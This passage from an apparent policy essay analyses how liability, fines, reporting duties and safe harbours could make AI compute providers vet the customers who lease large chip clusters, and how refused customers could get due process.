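A compute provider can find out who is leasing 5,000 chips much more easily than it can tell what the finished model will do. For large leases, a rule that penalises providers for skipping checks therefore suits them better than one that makes them pay for harm. Other rules work better for people renting a few machines and for the biggest AI developers. But even a well-chosen rule will fail if breaking it is profitable.

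### When refusing a customer pays

Suppose a customer offers a provider a $100 million contract that would bring in $20 million of profit. The law forbids the provider to accept, perhaps because the customer has no licence for the model it wants to train. If regulators catch one such violation in ten, the provider's expected loss from accepting is a tenth of the penalty, so refusing is more profitable only if the penalty is above $200 million.

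US export law and the 2024 plan for customer checks both cap the civil penalty for a deal this large at twice its value, which here is $200 million. A provider that expected the maximum penalty would just break even by taking the customer. If it expected the regulator to settle for half, it would expect to profit.

This result does not depend on the size of the contract. If *m* is the profit as a share of the contract's value, *k* is the penalty as a multiple of that value, and *p* is the chance of getting caught, the provider should refuse when *p* is greater than *m* / *k*. With a penalty of twice the contract's value, the provider should refuse when *p* is above one in ten if its profit margin is 20%, or above one in five if the margin is 40%.

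The penalty needed to deter a provider depends on the profit it would lose by refusing the unlicensed customer. The table assumes that the chips would otherwise sit idle. If the provider could lease them to someone else for a profit of $15 million, refusing would reduce its profit by only $5 million, and any penalty above $50 million would be enough.

| Situation | Expected loss from accepting | What the provider does |
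|---|---|---|
| Regulators catch one violation in ten | $20 million | Breaks even |
| They catch one in five | $40 million | Refuses |
| They catch one in twenty | $10 million | Accepts |
| They catch one in ten, and the provider also loses access to new chips worth $300 million in future profit | $50 million | Refuses |
| They catch one in ten, but the provider can pay only $50 million | $5 million | Accepts |

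The threat of losing access to chips would be a sufficient deterrent here without any fine, since a tenth of $300 million is more than the profit. But it has little effect on a company that somebody set up for a single contract and doesn't mind closing. If that company can pay only $50 million, regulators would have to catch more than 40% of violations to deter it.

The government could require anyone renting out large clusters to post a bond, which it would keep if the provider broke the rules. A $200 million bond would put the poor provider in the same position as a rich one. But if the bond cost 2% a year, an honest provider would pay $4 million annually, which is a fifth of its profit if the contract ran for one year, and this expense would burden small neoclouds most.

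For a provider that can pay, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect in this example as doubling the penalty. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that certainty of punishment matters far more than severity in practice, so money spent on monitoring may achieve more than a higher statutory maximum. They rely on criminology, which may describe individual offenders better than companies that can calculate expected penalties, and *The New Gatekeepers* describes studies of optimal deterrence as inconclusive. Improving detection is still more practical because a regulator can investigate more under existing law, while only the legislature can raise the maximum penalty.

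### Strict liability and the poorest provider

Under strict liability, a rich provider would raise its prices, investigate risky customers or turn them away, but a poor one would have much less reason to do so.

Suppose a customer's model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $50 billion of damage. A provider that could pay the full amount would have to add $5 million to the price of the lease. A provider that could pay only $50 million would need to add just $5,000, because bankruptcy would protect it from the rest. The customer would probably choose the poorer provider, which would also have less reason to check its customers. Honest customers would be tempted to follow, because the richer provider would charge them for other people's risks, as in Hamdani's argument about fees.

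Large customers could also buy their own chips. Van Loo points out that a firm may bring outside services in-house if the law makes it liable for its contractors. In cloud computing, the provider would be liable but the customer would bring the work in-house, since a developer with its own data centre doesn't have to cover a provider's liability. That developer would then have no outside gatekeeper.

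Strict liability makes more sense for material that is harmful in any context. For AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that joint and several liability may be appropriate, which would let a victim collect the full amount from any company in the chain that produced them. A cloud company that runs a ready-made image model for its customers can test the model and filter its output. There is much less reason to hold a company liable if it rents out bare machines, because it can't do either.

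### What reasonable care would mean

A negligence rule would spare careful providers, but a court or regulator would have to decide how much care is enough. *From Compute to Coercion* offers some criteria in a proposal about AI-enabled cyberattacks, influence campaigns and surveillance that one state uses against another short of war. Under the proposal, a provider's duties would depend on how severe and likely the harm is, what the provider knows about the risk, how much control it has over the infrastructure and leverage over the customer, and what measures are reasonably available to it. The duties might include identifying customers, keeping records, reporting certain activities and suspending particular customers.

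The proposal is for regulators, but a court could use the same criteria. Suppose a $50,000 investigation would reduce the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one in 100,000. It would prevent $100,000 of expected harm, so a careful provider would pay for it. For a customer renting 16 chips, the same investigation might prevent a few dollars of expected harm and cost most of three months' rent.

Providers would probably copy one another's checks and keep thorough records of them, some of it for show. Van Loo describes a health-care company that sent a telemarketer written reprimands, then emailed to say it had sent them only so "nobody can say that I never told them lol". The email came to light in a Federal Trade Commission lawsuit.

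Honest customers would pay for the checks but not for disasters other customers cause. They would be worse off in the early years, before courts had decided a few cases, because a cautious provider might refuse anyone whose business it didn't understand.

Victims could find it hard to win a claim against a compute provider. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that harms from AI are hard to trace to particular design choices, and that responsibility is spread across developers, application builders, deployers and users. A compute provider is usually a step further from the harm than any of these. The victim would also have to show that the check the provider skipped would have prevented the harm.

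Negligence therefore suits cases with obvious warning signs and a short chain of events, such as when a shell company leases a cluster and uses it to attack a hospital. It does little about a prohibited training run that hasn't hurt anyone yet, because there is no victim to bring a lawsuit.

### Knowledge and official notices

A knowledge standard intrudes least on honest customers, because the provider can leave them alone until it learns that something is wrong. But to avoid learning too much, the provider might stop collecting technical readings that it doesn't need for billing, or steer large customers towards bare-metal servers.

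The doctrine of wilful blindness limits this, but it is easier to allege than to prove. In December 2026, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang told Congress that he had been unaware of any diversion of chips to China through Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer. Representative Brian Mast accused him of "very willful blindness" (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). To find wilful blindness, a court would need evidence of what Huang suspected at the time.

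An official notice makes a provider's knowledge much easier to prove. If a regulator tells a provider that one of its customers is a front for a hacking group, the provider can't later claim it didn't know. Heim and colleagues suggest a similar procedure for large models. If there were credible evidence that someone had trained a sophisticated model, regulators could ask compute providers to verify that the developer had followed the rules, and a provider that found a violation would then know about it.

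This combination suits cases involving hackers and other small renters, whom a provider is unlikely to find by itself. Because losing one of these customers costs the provider little, it will usually act on a notice without asking many questions, even if the notice is a competitor's false complaint. The law should therefore either count only notices from a public authority as proof of knowledge or penalise people who send false notices.

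### Fines for skipped checks

A regulator that can fine providers for missing procedures can act before anyone gets hurt. Curl and Rozenshtein advise lawmakers to consider whether anyone can observe compliance, which agency will enforce the rule, and whether the consequences are serious enough to deter. Procedures are easy to observe because an inspector can open the file on a $100 million lease and check for the owner's name and a copy of the licence.

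Providers would write the required steps into a script for their sales staff, and many would do nothing more. An inspector who only reads files can't tell whether the staff would have noticed that a customer had named a false owner. The regulator could find out by posing as a customer, as researchers have done with banks and company-formation firms. This would be much faster than waiting for a dangerous customer to come to light. If a provider's staff skipped the ownership check on one application in ten, twenty fictitious applications would have an 88% chance of exposing at least one lapse, and five would have a 41% chance.

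All large customers would face the same paperwork, so providers' staff would rely less on hunches about who seems foreign or unfamiliar. A start-up with investors in six countries would still wait longer for chips than a publicly listed company. The law could exempt people renting a few machines from the checks by setting a threshold in chips or computing power.

These fines suit cases where a customer leases thousands of chips while hiding its owners or lacking a licence. They would have required the provider in the medical-imaging case to find out who its customer was. They don't help when a well-known developer has its paperwork in order but skips a safety test.

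### Reports and a safe harbour

A provider loses much less by reporting a famous developer than by refusing to serve it, because after a report the government decides whether to stop the work. The developer keeps using the provider's chips in the meantime, though it may not know that officials are studying its business.

Banks' experience suggests that a duty to report anything suspicious would produce too many reports. *From Compute to Coercion* would limit reporting to defined high-risk activity. A regulator could, for example, require a report whenever 29,000 chips work together for a week and the provider has no licence on file. The regulator would then learn about unlicensed runs, but seldom about skipped safety tests, which most providers wouldn't know about.

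A safe harbour would reward providers that reported. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes one for AI developers that join a private oversight scheme, protecting them from tort claims when users misuse their models. It recommends full protection, which gives companies the most reason to join, but also describes weaker versions. The protection could apply only below a limit, such as $500 million of property damage or a certain number of deaths. Alternatively, courts could apply a presumption in the company's favour that the victim could rebut.

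Both of the weaker versions seem better for compute providers than full immunity, which would let a provider report a customer and keep renting chips to it. With a limit on liability, a provider that could afford to pay for a disaster would still have a reason to prevent one. With a presumption, a victim could win by showing that the provider leased the customer more chips soon after reporting it. The framework also does not affect liability under other statutes, so a similar safe harbour for compute providers could coexist with fines for skipped checks.

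A safe harbour would be worth little to compute providers at present, because *Cox* and *Taamneh* suggest that providers would seldom lose a lawsuit over what their customers do. Congress would have to create that liability before protection from it would be useful.

### Making the developer pay instead

Legislators have mostly concentrated on AI developers. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Several senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. In Europe, the proposed AI Liability Directive would have addressed some of these questions, but the European Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced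 AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left and the case for trying again.

The draft SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican in the US House, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of three serious bills on frontier AI now before Congress.

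There is little point in making the compute provider liable too if the developer can pay for the harm, a court has jurisdiction over it, and the victims can trace the damage to its model. The developer also knows far more about its model than the provider does, and adding a second defendant would mainly make the lawsuit more expensive.

The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, applies a similar idea to deployers, the companies that put a developer's system to use. They could be liable for misusing the system or modifying it without permission. But according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), they could ask a court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and solvent. The bill's text, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee as *AI LEAD Act*, also has a section on registering agents for foreign AI companies,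 presumably so that American victims have someone to sue.

Congress could extend this idea to compute providers. A provider could get out of a lawsuit by naming a customer that was solvent and within reach of the courts. Providers would have a strong reason to avoid shell companies, and to check a customer's finances and insurance before leasing it a large cluster. They wouldn't have to judge whether the customer's model was dangerous. The medical-imaging company could qualify by identifying its owners and buying insurance, though some honest start-ups might not find an insurer.

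Developer liability and provider duties reinforce each other when the developer is poor or hidden. If the developer is a shell company, the provider's records may be the only way to find the people behind it. Provider duties also help against deliberate misconduct, which may fall outside the SAFE AI Act's liability for *unintended* actions.

Some harms are too serious to leave to compensation afterwards. The draft bill would let the commerce secretary block the release of a dangerous model and issue emergency orders to halt one. The emergency power would start almost as soon as the bill became law, while most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If a developer ignored an emergency order, its compute provider could enforce the order by switching off the chips.

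Providers could also help verify what developers tell the government. The draft would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to set limits on how fast models' capabilities grow or on the inputs used to develop them. If the center limited computing power, it could check a developer's figures against the provider's bills.

Dividing responsibility can also make each party less likely to act. Van Loo cites evidence that this happens among agencies with overlapping jurisdictions, partly because each feels less pressure, and suspects that something similar happens between a regulator, a firm and the firm's contractors. If the developer, the compute provider and the Commerce Department all had to decide whether a model was dangerous, each might leave it to the others. Providers would be more useful with narrower duties, such as recording who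 has the chips, measuring how much the chips are used and cutting off the supply when an official orders it.

### What providers owe the customers they refuse

Van Loo warns that if governments design this kind of private enforcement poorly, it will create "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". US agencies are subject to the Administrative Procedure Act, and people can request their records under the Freedom of Information Act. Neither law covers a company that turns a customer away on the government's behalf. A customer's constitutional claim would probably fail too, because courts rarely treat private companies as part of the state. The Supreme Court declined to do so even for an electricity company with a monopoly.

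Customers can punish an unfair company by leaving, but Van Loo expects this to achieve little where switching is difficult. When chips are scarce, a start-up that has lost its cluster may be unable to find another provider.

A statute that requires providers to refuse some customers should also require them to give reasons. An honest customer will know what to fix if the provider says it could not verify who controls the customer's holding company. A full account of the power readings that made the provider suspicious, however, would help a dishonest customer disguise its next training run, so the provider could instead give the customer a short explanation and show the evidence to an independent reviewer.

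The reviewer should decide appeals within days, because mistaken pauses are expensive. If the provider mistakenly paused the medical-imaging company's 5,000 chips for three days, the company would owe about $720,000 in rent for chips it couldn't use. Losing two months of training as well would waste about another $14 million, so the provider should save the partly trained model before stopping the job. If the provider had no reasonable grounds for the pause, it could refund the rent. A refund of that size would discourage careless pauses without deterring the provider from acting on real danger.

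Confidentiality matters because many cloud companies also build AI and may compete with their customers. Van Loo describes Amazon as notorious for hiring outside businesses, studying them closely and then taking over the work itself. If monitoring requires commercially sensitive information, a public agency or an outside inspector may do it better than the provider. The inspector could examine the customer's code and tell the provider only whether the job may continue.

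### Who supervises the provider

Van Loo thinks public supervision can address much of the concern about accountability, and gives an example from finance. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that credit reporting agencies were not doing enough to monitor the companies that supplied their data. Two years later, it reported that the agencies were watching for suppliers who broke the rules and had ways of dealing with them, such as refusing their data. The bureau also published some of its findings.

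A regulator could supervise compute providers in the same way, by reading a sample of refusals and publishing how many customers each provider turned away, on what grounds, and how many won their appeals. Supervising a large firm that the agency already regulates costs less than supervising a new set of private inspectors.

The agency still needs enough staff. When Van Loo was writing, the bureau had 416 people to examine Goldman Sachs, Citibank and many other large banks, while Goldman Sachs alone had about 950 in compliance. This gap helps explain why governments rely on private enforcers, but it also shows how thinly a regulator's staff may be spread. The agency's job would be more manageable if the rules applied only to large leases, which are relatively few.

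Supervision does not protect a company if the supervisor abuses its power. An official who wanted to hurt a company could phone its compute provider and put nothing in writing. A statute could make this harder by listing the only permissible grounds for a cutoff and requiring a written order from a named official, which would expire unless that official renewed it. Providers would also have to record informal requests. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the SAFE AI Act would combine strong government oversight with due process. Due process for developers alone would not protect a start-up whose provider had cut it off.

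Van Loo suggests having an inspector general investigate private enforcers. This might expose a regulator that was using cloud companies to pursue grudges. But a federal inspector general usually belongs to the same executive branch as the regulator, so a customer that suspected the White House had ordered its service cut off would still need a court that could restore it quickly.
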